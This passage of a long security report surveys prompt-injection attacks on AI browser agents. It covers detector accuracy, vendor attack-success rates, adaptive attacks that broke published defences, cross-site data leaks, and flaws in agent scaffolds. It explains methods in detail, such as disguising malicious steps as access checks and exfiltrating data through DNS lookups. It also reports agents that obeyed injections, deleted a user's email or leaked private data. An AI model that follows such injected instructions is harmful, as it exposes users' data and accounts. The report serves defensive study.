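| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 68.7% | 71.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |

BrowseSafe-Guard, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained only for this task, costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with roughly $19 to $181 for the leading general models. Its lead probably comes partly from training on pages from the same collection as the test pages, while the general models were given only a written policy.

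Half of the test pages contain an attack, but injections are much rarer on the web. Suppose an agent reads 100,000 pages and 100 of them contain an injection. At the rates for page code, BrowseSafe-Guard would catch 98 of them and also flag about 1,350 harmless pages, so 93% of its warnings would be wrong. GPT-6 Astra would catch 97 and flag about 14,300 harmless pages.

A scaffold that blocks every flagged page will therefore interfere with ordinary work. When Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the agent's success on tasks with no attack fell from 97.9% to 91.2%. Anthropic instead warns the model, which disrupts less work when the alarm is false but leaves the model under attack to decide how to respond.

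The page format also affects which attacks a detector finds, even when every format contains the whole injection. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single format, but 87.7% when a flag in any of three text formats counted as a catch. Some models did worse on screenshots. GPT-5.4 nano's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 78.4 on its best text format to 37.5 on screenshots. BrowseSafe-Guard's screenshot version scored 93.3 with 6.1% false alarms.

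About nine in ten injections in the collection are in English. In 24.4% of the pairs, the injection shares no language with the page around it, and most of these are English injections on pages in another language. Chen and colleagues do not break down detection scores by language, so it is unclear whether a mismatch makes an injection easier to spot, or how well the detectors detect injections in languages other than English.

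A detector also has to keep up with new attacks. Chen and colleagues sorted the real injections by persuasion method, position on the page and goal. They counted 481 combinations by the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026, and new ones appeared in every quarter.

A model can recognise an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify each attacked page, and separately to carry out the user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, Opus 5.5 on 15.8% and GPT-5.5 on 2.0%. The study counted any move towards the injected instruction as following it, even adopting a tone that only the injection had asked for, and the prompt told the agents not to pause for confirmation. These percentages are therefore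 much higher than the rate at which attackers would get what they wanted, but they support running the classifier as a separate step instead of relying on the agent to notice attacks as it works.

### Published success rates for browser agents

Testers count success in two main ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that worked, and the rate per scenario is the share of test environments in which at least one attempt worked. VentureBeat explains that, for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional red-teamers (people paid to attack a system to test it) make ten attempts in each of 129 web environments. If, for example, one attempt succeeded in each of 20 environments and all the others failed, the rate per attempt would be 20 out of 1,290, or 1.6%, and the rate per scenario would be 20 out of 129, or 15.5%.

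The published tests also differ in their attackers. Anthropic's August 2025 pilot used 123 test cases covering 29 scenarios. In one, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted the user's email without asking. The November 2025 test used an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques. For a later test, Anthropic collected stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* takes its figure from the model's July 2026 system card.

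| Test and model | Attacker's effort | Safeguards outside the model | Success rate | Counted per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pilot, August 2025 | 123 prepared cases | None | 23.6% | Test case |
| | | Pilot safeguards | 11.2% | |
| Anthropic, November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts per environment | None | 8.0% | Attack the model encountered |
| | | Older safeguards | 7.6% | |
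| | | Improved safeguards | 1.4% | |
| Opus 5 system card, July 2026 | 129 browser scenarios | Anthropic's own software | 0% | Same by either count |
| Anthropic, August 2026, Opus 4.5 | Professional red-teamers' attacks, number of attempts not given | None | 17.6% | Attack that reached the model |
| | | Best of November 2025 | 16.7% | |
| Same test, Opus 5 | As above | None | 3.8% | As above |
| | | Probes and action classifier | 0% | |
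| Same test, Fable 5 | As above | Probes and action classifier | 0.3% | As above |
| Chen and colleagues, October 2026, Sonnet 5 | Up to 64 attempts, revised after each failure | None | 30.7% | Task |
| Same test, GPT-5.5 | As above | None | 65.2% | Task |
| Same test, Gemini 3.1 Pro | As above | None | 92.9% | Task |

Anthropic changed the test along the way, so the table does not show a steady fall from 23.6% to zero. Without outside safeguards, Opus 4.5, which appears twice, had an attack success rate of 8.0% in November 2025 and 17.6% on the stronger test in 2026. Anthropic also changed the model's reasoning setting and the grading, so the attacks may not explain the whole difference.

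The safeguards held up less well than the model on the stronger test. In November 2025, improved safeguards cut the success rate from 8.0% to 1.4%. On the newer attacks, the best safeguards from that month cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The classifiers seem to have learned to recognise the earlier attacks, with little of this carrying over to new ones. The zero success rate for Opus 5 with the latest safeguards may hold up better, because the action classifier does not depend on recognising an attack's wording, but outside researchers have not yet published a test of it.

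Comparisons between models are more reliable within a single test. With the same stronger attacks and no outside safeguards, Opus 5's attack success rate was less than a quarter of Opus 4.5's. On the original test from the pilot, no attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 even without probes and classifiers, so Anthropic retired that test. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. However, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic compared as agents, so a model that resists injected instructions is not necessarily cautious about harmful requests from its user. Anthropic has since released newer models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

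A score of zero also has a margin of error. If 129 scenarios are a random sample and no attack succeeds, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. This estimate applies only to attackers as skilled as the testers.

Other comparisons between companies come from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan that is not specific to browsers. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the results. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Anthropic chose which results to present in its own system card.

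### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. The probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the probability that all 100 attempts fail is $0.99^{100} \approx 0.366$, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

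Attempts on an agent are not independent, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Imagine 100 scenarios with an average success rate of 1% per attempt. If every scenario has a 1% rate, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will succeed at least once in about 63 of them. If attempts always succeed in one scenario and never in the other 99, the average is still 1%, but the attacker will succeed in only that one, however many attempts they make. A failed attempt makes it more likely that the scenario is a difficult one, so the next attempt is less likely than average to succeed.

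Learning has the opposite effect, because an attacker who studies each failure can make the tenth attempt better than the first. The next table compares measured results with what the formula predicts from the success rate of a single attempt. The first five rows come from Gray Swan's benchmark and a test of Opus 4.6 operating programs on a screen, as reported by Schneier, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat. The last three come from Chen and colleagues, whose first attempt was always an unchanged injection from their collection.

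| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.6, on-screen programs | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 64 | 73% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 64 | 27% | 65.2% |
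| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 64 | 32% | 95.4% |

The formula overstates the attacker's chances in the first six rows and badly understates them in the last two. GPT-5.5 looked about four times as resistant as Sonnet 5 on the first attempt, but once the attacker had adapted, attacks succeeded on twice as many tasks against GPT-5.5 as against Sonnet 5. A low success rate for unchanged attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist a persistent attacker, and ranking two models by that rate can put them in the wrong order.

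The 63% example still shows that a success rate has no clear meaning without the number of attempts. Anthropic's 1.4% from November 2025 is an average over attacks, and the attacker had 100 attempts in each environment. Each figure in that test covers 2,200 to 3,200 attacks, so 1.4% is about 30 to 45 successes. These could all come from one weak environment, or be spread so widely that an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once in most environments.

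### What a determined attacker achieves

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. They used adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises repeatedly in response to the defence. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

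Their automated attacks all follow a similar loop. A program proposes attacks, measures how well each one works, and uses the promising ones to write the next batch. In one version, reinforcement learning trains the model that writes the attacks. In another, a language model alters the best attempts so far. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

Simple additions to the prompt gave almost no protection against the adaptive search. Spotlighting marks untrusted text with special symbols to help the model distinguish it from trusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. One successful injection presented the harmful action as an access check that the agent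 had to complete before it could do the user's task. Repeating the task did not help, because the agent treated the harmful action as part of it.

Training on known attacks did no better. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, succeeded 2% of the time when they were fixed and 96% of the time when they were adaptive. Nasr and colleagues compare this with earlier research on image recognition, where training against a fixed set of attacks also failed. In that research, training gave meaningful protection only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack they had used. OpenAI's process for Atlas is closer to that than to training on a fixed list, so there is reason to expect it to work better than MetaSecAlign's training did.

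The search also succeeded against classifiers, more than 90% of the time for three detectors, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time for a fourth, PIGuard. Many successful injections contained nothing obviously hostile. One was a note about a supposed new company policy that required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a temporary file. A detector that flagged notes like this would also flag many genuine ones.

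MELON, a more elaborate defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise the content the agent has read. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the content must have caused it, not the user. The search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked. Given that information, it added a sentence telling the agent to ignore the injection if it was only summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time.

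These attackers had advantages that real ones may lack. They could spend heavily on computing, and when they attacked a detector, they could see its confidence score after every attempt. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken at all, not how much it would cost. Human participants had less information, but taken together they succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

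Chen and colleagues applied this method to newer models and to web pages. Their system, BrowseSafe-Adapt, starts from a real injection and runs the agent in a sandbox, a closed copy of the environment with invented private data. A fixed check tests whether the attack reached its goal. If it didn't, one model uses the agent's record to explain the failure, another rewrites the injection, and then the sandbox resets for the next attempt. Every so often, the system drops its latest revisions and returns to the original injection or the best versions so far.

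Unchanged injections succeeded on at most 4% of the 1,024 tasks for each of seven models. After up to 64 attempts, the success rate was between 79% and 95% for five of the models and lower for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. On 284 tasks, the attacker eventually succeeded against all seven. Corrupting an agent's answer was much easier than making the agent change something, such as a file or a message. Against Sonnet 5, the attacker reached 40.6% of the goals that involved only the answer and 7.9% of those that required a change. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81.4% and 28.5%.

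The agents ran in the researchers' sandbox and not in the vendors' products, so the results do not measure Claude in Chrome with its probes and action classifier. Several of the researchers also work at Perplexity, which sells a competing browser. But they did test one outside safeguard against the adaptive attacker, their own BrowseSafe-Guard:

| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Original injection | Within 8 attempts | Within 64 attempts |
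|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 4.0% | 78.9% | 93.6% |
| With BrowseSafe-Guard | 1.4% | 60.4% | 84.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but the attacker still succeeded on 84% of tasks. In 848 of these 862 successes, the attacker found a version of the injection that passed the detector. In the other 14, the attacker reached the goal even though the detector had blocked the page, in some cases by disrupting the user's task. The detector raised the average number of attempts from 9.7 to 17.0. The user might not notice a successful attack, because in 182 of the 194 cases where an attack on the guarded agent changed something, the agent also completed the user's task.

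### How much is a lower rate worth?

When Anthropic reported that the attack success rate in the pilot had fallen from 23.6% to 11.2%, the software developer Simon Willison called the lower figure "a catastrophic failure rate". He had trouble imagining how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. In November 2025, Anthropic said that its much lower rate of about 1% still represented meaningful risk.

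OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody expects to eliminate, and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to find them before criminals do. The argument is strong when attacks target the general public. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious comment, the attacker can expect about 100 victims at a success rate of 1%, and about 10 at 0.1%. These expected numbers are the same even if the attempts are not independent, and a tenfold drop may leave too little profit to justify the attack. Most of the injections researchers have found on live websites are crude, which also suggests that moderate defences stop a large share of the attacks agents meet today.

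The argument is weaker for an attacker who wants one particular victim. Such an attacker can subscribe to the same product, test injections in private until one works, and then send it once. The average success rate of untested attempts is therefore a poor measure of the danger to that victim. Vendors can make this testing harder by watching for it. They can also update their models and classifiers often, which may stop a tested injection from working before it is sent, although an attacker with a valuable target can start again.

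The harm from that one successful attack depends on what the agent can access. In the post describing its automated attacker, OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts when a task did not need them, and to avoid broad requests such as asking it to review their email and take whatever action was needed.

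## What happens to the browser's separation between websites?

An agentic browser still enforces the same-origin policy, but that policy restricts only scripts. The agent can still copy data from one website to another. In benchmark tests published in June 2026, injected instructions made two commercial products leak private data to another site in roughly two thirds of runs. A check in the scaffold can catch most of these transfers, but it also interrupts transfers the user wanted and misses attacks that stay within one site.

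### How the agent carries data that a script cannot

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a booking reference in an email and then post a question on a travel forum. The browser's same-origin policy stops the forum's scripts from reading the mailbox. But the email is still in the interaction history when the agent opens the forum, and someone can leave a comment there instructing the agent to include the reference and the user's address in its post. If the model follows the instruction, it copies both from the history into the text box. The browser receives only typing on the forum's page, and the same-origin check never runs because no script tried to read the mailbox.

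An agent can also change data as it carries it from one page to another. A script that reads another page's data gets it unchanged and from a single origin, but an agent may summarise or translate what it read, or calculate an average from figures on three sites. Wang and colleagues point out that a browser would then have to determine which earlier pages the new text came from, which browsers have never had to do.

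### A bank page inside an attacker's page

A web page can display a page from another site inside a frame (an iframe). Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe how an agent could leak data from the framed page to the page around it:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which loads the user's bank in a frame.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. The model receives the content of both pages, including an instruction from the attacker to cover the framed page in the summary and enter the summary into a form.
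4. The model obeys and types the bank details into the form on the attacker's page.
5. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the details.

This version works only if the bank's security settings are lax. The bank must not have blocked other sites from framing its pages, and its cookie settings must let the browser send the user's login cookie when the bank appears inside another site's page. Without that cookie, the frame shows only what a logged-out visitor would see. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that, for these reasons, frames on the modern web seldom contain secrets.

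The reverse attack is more worrying. The outer page is sensitive, such as a webmail site, and the attacker controls an advertisement in a frame on it. The user is visiting the mail site directly and has already signed in, so neither precondition applies. The agent still has to read both pages, be able to act on them, and follow the injected instructions.

### Seven products compared

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested for these abilities with simple pages. The outer page stated that Alice likes cats, and a framed page from another site stated that she likes horses. If an agent mentioned horses when asked which animals Alice likes, it had read the frame. When an agent did not do as they asked, they tried at least three times in new chats. The table gives some of their results from January and February 2026. Atlas is listed twice because its Agent Mode behaved differently.

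| Product | Reads a framed page from another site | Reads other sites' tabs | Types into a page for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in auto browse |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
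| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the complete data theft on Atlas in Agent Mode, in both directions. Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet had the abilities the attack needs but refused the researchers' simple injections, and the researchers did not try to develop better ones. They conclude that the same-origin policy in these products is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

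Claude in Chrome could also run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. In one demonstration, instructions in a framed page led Claude to rewrite part of the outer page, which belonged to another site. The user first had to type "Yes" in the chat, so the demonstration shows only what a successful injection could do.

The safer designs gave up a good deal of capability. Firefox gave the model only the text of the outer page, in a fixed prompt that the user sent by clicking a summary button. Copilot did not appear to detect frames in a page. Neither product could have booked the train ticket, nor could Brave Leo. Every design that hid other sites' frames from the model also hid frames from the same site, which the same-origin policy would have allowed it to read. Edge let Copilot read every open tab without asking, but Copilot could not type into a page, so an attacker could not receive the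 data through a form.

These tests show only what each agent did, and an agent may be capable of more. In early trials, Atlas in ordinary mode sometimes included framed text in its summaries, but later it consistently left this text out. Roesner and Kohlbrenner suspect that the model had learned to do so. If so, a cleverer prompt might bring the text back. Firefox's restriction is in the software, so no prompt can change it.

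Three accounts of how vendors responded conflict, though all agree that Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings. According to the paper, OpenAI declined the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, while Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's project page, updated on 15 April 2026, lists Firefox both as having declined and as not having replied. According to a news item from the University of Washington, where both researchers work, Perplexity and OpenAI declined, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Perplexity may have replied after the paper was finished, and the project page may then have listed Firefox as declining by mistake.

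### Old web attacks in a new form

The security company Trail of Bits attacked several agentic browsers and found problems resembling those web developers had spent decades fixing. Its January 2026 write-up, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, does not name the products because their vendors declined coordinated disclosure.

Its threat model has four trust zones, areas between which data should not move freely. They are the chat context, where the agent keeps its conversation and working state; the outside servers that run the model; the websites the user visits, each a separate zone; and the rest of the internet, including anything an attacker controls. Data can cross between these zones in four harmful ways:

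- INJECTION brings untrusted text into the chat context, for example from a web page or a PDF.
- CTX_IN ("context in") brings private data from the user's websites into the chat context, and from there to the company that runs the model.
- REV_CTX_IN ("reverse context in") uses the chat context to change the user's browsing state, such as a login or the browsing history.
- CTX_OUT ("context out") sends data from the chat context to the outside network.

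Trail of Bits compares its attacks to two older ones, cross-site scripting (XSS) and cross-site request forgery (CSRF). In XSS, an attacker gets a script to run as part of someone else's web page. The script can arrive in a link the victim opens (reflected XSS), or the site can store it and serve it to every visitor (persistent XSS). In CSRF, a malicious page makes the victim's browser send a request to another site. The browser attaches the victim's cookies, so the site treats the request as genuine.

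| What the agent did | Violations combined | Older attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon | INJECTION | Reflected XSS |
| Put the user's name into a web address and opened it | INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Reflected XSS |
| Read a site where the user was signed in and leaked what it found | INJECTION, CTX_IN, CTX_OUT | CSRF |
| Leaked Instagram contacts or messages because of a direct message | INJECTION, CTX_OUT | Persistent XSS |
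| Signed the user in to the attacker's account | INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | None named |
| Added illegal websites to the browsing history | INJECTION, REV_CTX_IN | None named |

The forced login also has a close precedent in login CSRF, in which the victim enters private information into an account that the attacker can open. The comparison with ordinary CSRF understates the problem, because the agent reads the other site's reply and can pass it on. In ordinary CSRF, a forged request can change something on the other site, but the same-origin policy normally prevents the attacker from reading the reply.

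A list of permitted sites did not stop these leaks. In one test, the agent put the stolen data in front of a permitted site's name, as in `leaked-data.wikipedia.org`. No such site exists, but the browser still has to look up the address, and anyone watching unencrypted lookups can read the data in it. In another test, the agent searched Google for the data together with very unusual words, and the attacker could find the query in Google's statistics for website owners.

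Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The scaffold would keep a list of every origin whose content had entered the chat. If the list were empty, the agent could send requests anywhere. If it held one origin, the agent could contact only that origin. If it held two or more, the agent could send no requests, because nobody could tell which origin had influenced the model. This would rule out a good deal of ordinary work, although Trail of Bits calls it flexible. For example, an agent comparing train fares could not open a second ticket site after reading the first.

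### How often agents leak data between sites

Wang and colleagues built SOPBench to measure data leaks between websites. They distinguish passive violations, where the agent transfers data without any attack, from proactive violations, where an attacker's injection causes the transfer.

For the proactive test, Wang and colleagues generated imitations of ten kinds of website that hold private data, including banks, airlines, mailboxes and pharmacies. They paired each kind with imitations of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms, where the data could leak, for 50 combinations. In each run, the user first gave the agent a task that involved private data, such as a payment card. The user then moved to the second site and asked for something ordinary, such as a reply to a comment. That site contained an injected instruction to write out the private data. The researchers counted a violation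 only if the agent wrote exactly the data specified in the instruction.

The researchers tested three open-source agents (VisualWebArena, SeeAct and BrowserOS) with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and o3, running each combination 100 times. They had to operate the two commercial browsers by hand, so they ran each combination only three times. Across all 50 combinations, Atlas with GPT-5.5 leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66%. Comet leaked it in between 61% and 67% of runs with each of its three models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These samples are too small to distinguish rates this close.

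The destination site made more difference than which commercial browser was used. The two commercial browsers leaked data to Google Forms in 116 of 120 runs, but to X in 68 of 120. An attacker can write an entire Google Form, where requests for personal details look normal, but controls only a post or a comment on the other sites.

The leak rate also depended on the scaffold. With the same handwritten injections and model, GPT-5.4, the average leak rate to X was 95% in SeeAct, 61% in VisualWebArena and 54% in BrowserOS. BrowserOS's system prompt warns the model about prompt injection, which may explain part of the gap. The warning gave limited protection against a more persistent attacker. When Wang and colleagues used one language model to rewrite the injections and another to score them, BrowserOS's average leak rate to Reddit rose from 20% to just over half.

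BrowserOS leaked data on saved copies of real pages as well as on imitation pages, which might be easier to attack. The leak rate on the saved copies was 40% to 100% of runs, depending on the model and the sites. A more important limitation is that the private data was always in the agent's history before the attack began, so the rates apply to an agent that has just handled sensitive data. If a scaffold started each task with an empty history, there would be no data for this particular attack to steal.

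The passive violation rate was 100%, but it comes from a single, rather contrived situation. A page from one site contained a framed page from another, and the user asked BrowserOS to summarise the whole page and write the summary into a text box on it. With all three models, the agent included the framed page every time. Whether this is a violation is debatable, since the user asked for everything on the page. Wang and colleagues observed no passive violations when the two sites were on separate pages and there was no injection.

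### How SOPGuard checks a transfer

SOPGuard, also by Wang and colleagues, is an addition to the scaffold that tracks where data came from. They built it into BrowserOS. It works in four steps:

1. **Labelling.** Whenever the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text in a separate database, labelled with the page's origin.
2. **Propagation.** After each reply, it asks the model which pieces of the reply are new data and which stored items the model used to produce them. Each new piece gets the labels of all those items.
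3. **Checking.** Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard looks up the text's labels. If it has no entry for that text, it asks the model where the text came from.
4. **Confirmation.** If any label differs from the origin of the page, SOPGuard pauses the action, shows the user both origins and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny.

In symbols, suppose the model produced a piece of text $x$ from the stored items in a set $J$, and item $j$ has the label set $O_j$. Then

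$$O_x = \bigcup_{j \in J} O_j$$

and SOPGuard interrupts the agent if $O_x$ contains any origin other than that of the destination page. If the agent reads fares on two ticket sites and calculates the average, the result carries both labels. Typing it into either site would trigger a warning.

SOPGuard reduced the rate of both passive and proactive violations on SOPBench to zero. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer, and the number the agent completed did not change significantly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra questions to the model also cost money, but they did not measure how much. Their definition does not count a transfer that the user approves as a violation, so the result shows that SOPGuard interrupted every leak in the benchmark, but not that a real user would have clicked Deny.

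Wang and colleagues also tested whether five injection detectors could do the same job. None kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. WebSentinel, for instance, missed at most 1% of the attacked pages but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the site. Injection detectors also can't catch passive violations, which involve no injection.

### Do the labels survive a paraphrase?

SOPGuard's weak point is the propagation step. Ordinary code compares two origins, but once the agent has reworded something, SOPGuard relies only on the model to identify the new text's source. If the model leaves out a source, the text can pass the check.

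To measure this, Wang and colleagues had the agent read pages from two to ten origins and then derive new results in three steps, with some results based on earlier ones. People worked out the correct labels for each result. The score was the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of labels that appear in both the correct set and the predicted set, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct labels are A, B and C and the model predicts only A and B, the score is 2/3.

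GPT-5.4 and o3 averaged at least 0.955 at every number of origins, and o3 made no mistakes with up to six origins. GPT-5.4-mini stayed above 0.9 with up to eight. An average of 0.955 could mean that 4.5% of the results had completely wrong labels, or that 9% had labels that were half right. The dangerous mistake is to lose every label except the destination's own. If text from sites A and B loses only its A label and the agent then writes it to site C, the B label still triggers the warning.

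SOPGuard asks the model to report its sources accurately just after an attacker may have deceived it, so an attacker would try to make it misreport them. Wang and colleagues tested this with injections that also told the model to name the destination page as the text's only source. The handwritten versions hardly ever worked. Automatically optimised versions raised the violation rate slightly, after many more attempts than the original attack had needed. The tests covered only 100 cases, and Wang and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may exist. The defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also looked strong at first, so this result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

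### How many wanted transfers would trigger a warning?

By design, SOPGuard interrupts every transfer it detects between sites, including those the user wants, such as copying a delivery address from a shop into a message to a friend. A simpler method, in which every piece of text inherits the labels of everything in the history, would interrupt far more often. An agent that had once opened the user's mailbox would trigger a warning whenever it typed anything on another site. Wang and colleagues do not report how often SOPGuard, which applies labels more selectively, interrupts ordinary work.

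In an outside test, Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026, *SPIDES*) built 28 linked imitation websites and ran SOPGuard on 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which required moving data between sites. SOPGuard asked for approval 0.22 times per completed task, or about once every four or five. That is less often than the share of cross-site tasks would suggest, so some transfers probably went through without a warning. The researchers chose the proportion of cross-site tasks, and people who mostly use one site at a time would get fewer warnings.

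In the same test, between 53.2% and 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. Zverev and colleagues ran 56 attacks, assuming that the attacker had already deceived the model. For most of them, they replaced the model's choice of action with the attacker's as soon as the injection reached the model. The result is consistent with the zero on SOPBench, because 26 of the attacks stayed within one site, where SOPGuard has no second origin to compare. For example, a shop's review section has the same origin as the customer's account page, so an agent could post the customer's address in a public review without a warning. Half of the attacks also aimed to trigger a harmful action, such as a purchase, which need not involve moving any data.

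Zverev and colleagues conclude that restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary, because it permits harmful transfers within a site and obstructs useful ones between sites. Although they are promoting a competing system, which tracks data in more detail, their examples support this conclusion. Their system asked for approval 1.84 times per completed task, about eight times as often as SOPGuard, so SOPGuard interrupts users less partly because it checks less.

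## What security flaws lie in the code that connects the agent to the browser?

Some attacks on browser agents would work even if the model ignored all instructions on web pages. The scaffold receives the user's requests as messages from another part of the browser, and in many products it did not check which part had sent them. An attacker who could send such a message did not need to deceive the model, because the command arrived as a request from the user. In other products, the vendor had relaxed the browser's own rules to make the browser more useful to the agent. Programmers can fix most of these flaws with ordinary code, and vendors have already fixed many.

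### How the parts of an agentic browser communicate

A modern browser runs as several separate processes. A privileged main process handles files, the network and the browser's windows, while each website gets its own renderer process, which draws the page and runs its scripts. Chrome adopted this arrangement, called site isolation, in 2018, and it increased memory use by 9% to 13%. Browser makers expect attackers to sometimes take over a renderer through a bug in the drawing or script code. With site isolation, the attacker then controls a process that handles only one site, and normally needs a second bug to reach anything outside it.

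An agent has to work across these divisions. *Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper by Lee, Keum and colleagues at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, examined two open-source agentic browsers and seven extensions and found much the same design in all of them. A trusted background process holds the agent's powers and communicates with the language model. Small programs called content scripts run inside each web page's renderer and read or change the page for the agent. The user types requests into a panel that is separate from any page.

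In the train example, the panel would send the user's request to the background process as a message. The background process would call the model and have the content script on the ticket site fill in the boxes and return the page's text. Requests and page text therefore reach the background process through similar channels. For the design to be safe, the background process must accept new tasks only from the panel.

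Varonis' *Deep Dive into Architectural Vulnerabilities in Agentic LLM Browsers* explains that Copilot in Edge uses a privileged internal page to host a web application that Microsoft runs remotely, while Brave built Leo into the browser's own interface. When part of the agent is a website, the browser has to accept commands from it, so anyone who can insert code into the site may be able to command the agent.

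### Requests that the user never made

Lee and colleagues tested two attacks that begin when the victim's browser opens a malicious page. The page uses a memory-corruption bug to take over its own renderer. In the first attack, the page then sends the background process a message in the format the panel uses for a new task. In eight of the nine products, the background process accepted the message and the model worked on the task as if the user had typed it.

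The second attack doesn't need the model. Content scripts can usually read the extension's stored data, so a compromised renderer can request that data by posing as one. The main process checks only that the extension has a content script in that renderer, which is true whenever the agent is visiting the page. The attack extracted private data from all nine products.

| What the attacker could do | Products affected, out of nine |
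|---|---|
| Have the agent read pages from other sites | 8 |
| Have the agent open an address of the attacker's choice | 5 |
| Have the agent click buttons and type text | 3 |
| Have the agent use the user's past chats | 4 |
| Read the user's access key for a model service from storage | 7 |
| Read saved chats from storage | 5 |
| Read the user's name or email address from storage | 3 |

WebPilot was the one product that resisted the first attack. It can only read and summarise certain pages, so a forged request could not make it do anything dangerous. HARPA AI kept its data in storage that content scripts cannot open, but its developers then added a message channel that fetched the same data for any content script that requested it.

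In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a test copy of a conference website where the user was signed in, downloaded the user's submitted paper, and sent a summary of its abstract to the attacker. In another, the attacker stole a Nanobrowser user's chat history, which was about recruiting staff, and had the agent write and send a phishing email on the same subject from the user's Gmail account. Each attack took five or six steps. Lee and colleagues' indirect prompt injections failed when they needed several actions, although OpenAI's trained attacker managed much longer sequences against Atlas.

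These attacks are much harder to carry out than posting a comment, because the attacker must take over a renderer. Lee and colleagues used known bugs in an old version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Chrome is based, so an attacker would need a new bug to do the same to an up-to-date browser. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers disclosed about six memory-corruption flaws in Chrome each month, and at least one every two months let an attacker run code in a renderer. KomodoSec, a security firm, also points out that coding tools often include a specific version of Chromium, which can be months behind Chrome's security updates.

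### Repairs, and a redesign that made the attack easier

Fixing the first attack takes only a few lines of code. The browser's main process uses its own records to label every message with its sender's origin, so a compromised renderer cannot change the label. The background process only has to compare the label with the panel's address and discard any task that comes from elsewhere.

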